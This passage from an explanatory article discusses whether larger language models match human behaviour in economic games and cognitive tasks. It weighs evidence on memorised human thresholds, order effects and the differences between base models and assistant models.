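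Even a close match to human results can be accidental. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate from 85 percent to about 27 percent, which is within the human range, even though the game itself had not changed.

A larger model may also come closer to people because it has memorized more about how they behave. In another game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other can reject it, normally leaving both with nothing. People tend to reject offers below about a third. When Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting always earned 40 points, Qwen3-32B still accepted offers of 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have earned more. It had applied the familiar human threshold. The same model came closest to people in the 11–20 game, so recall could explain some of that result too.

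### Where each forecast holds

Dearnaley's forecast holds best for base models that predict what people choose or say, especially people who appear often in the training text. It also holds for models such as Centaur, which are later trained to match human choices. It fails for reading times, at least when they are estimated from the network's final predictions, and for a persistent minority of decision tasks. In these cases, a larger network still doesn't reproduce how people forget, hesitate or weigh risks.

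Feuillade-Montixi's doubts are closer to the evidence for ordinary assistants. Developers want these assistants to give correct and helpful answers, so more effective training can remove human errors as easily as the strange errors of a small network. ChatGPT-4 was a much better model than GPT-3 davinci-003, but its error rate on the trick questions was further from people's. Feuillade-Montixi was also right that there would be plenty to discover about such systems, as the reversed biases show, although a system can become more interesting to study without failing more often.

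The evidence is thinnest for the models people use most. Outside researchers can't repeat the Psych-201 comparison on the strongest commercial assistants unless the companies give them access to the base models.
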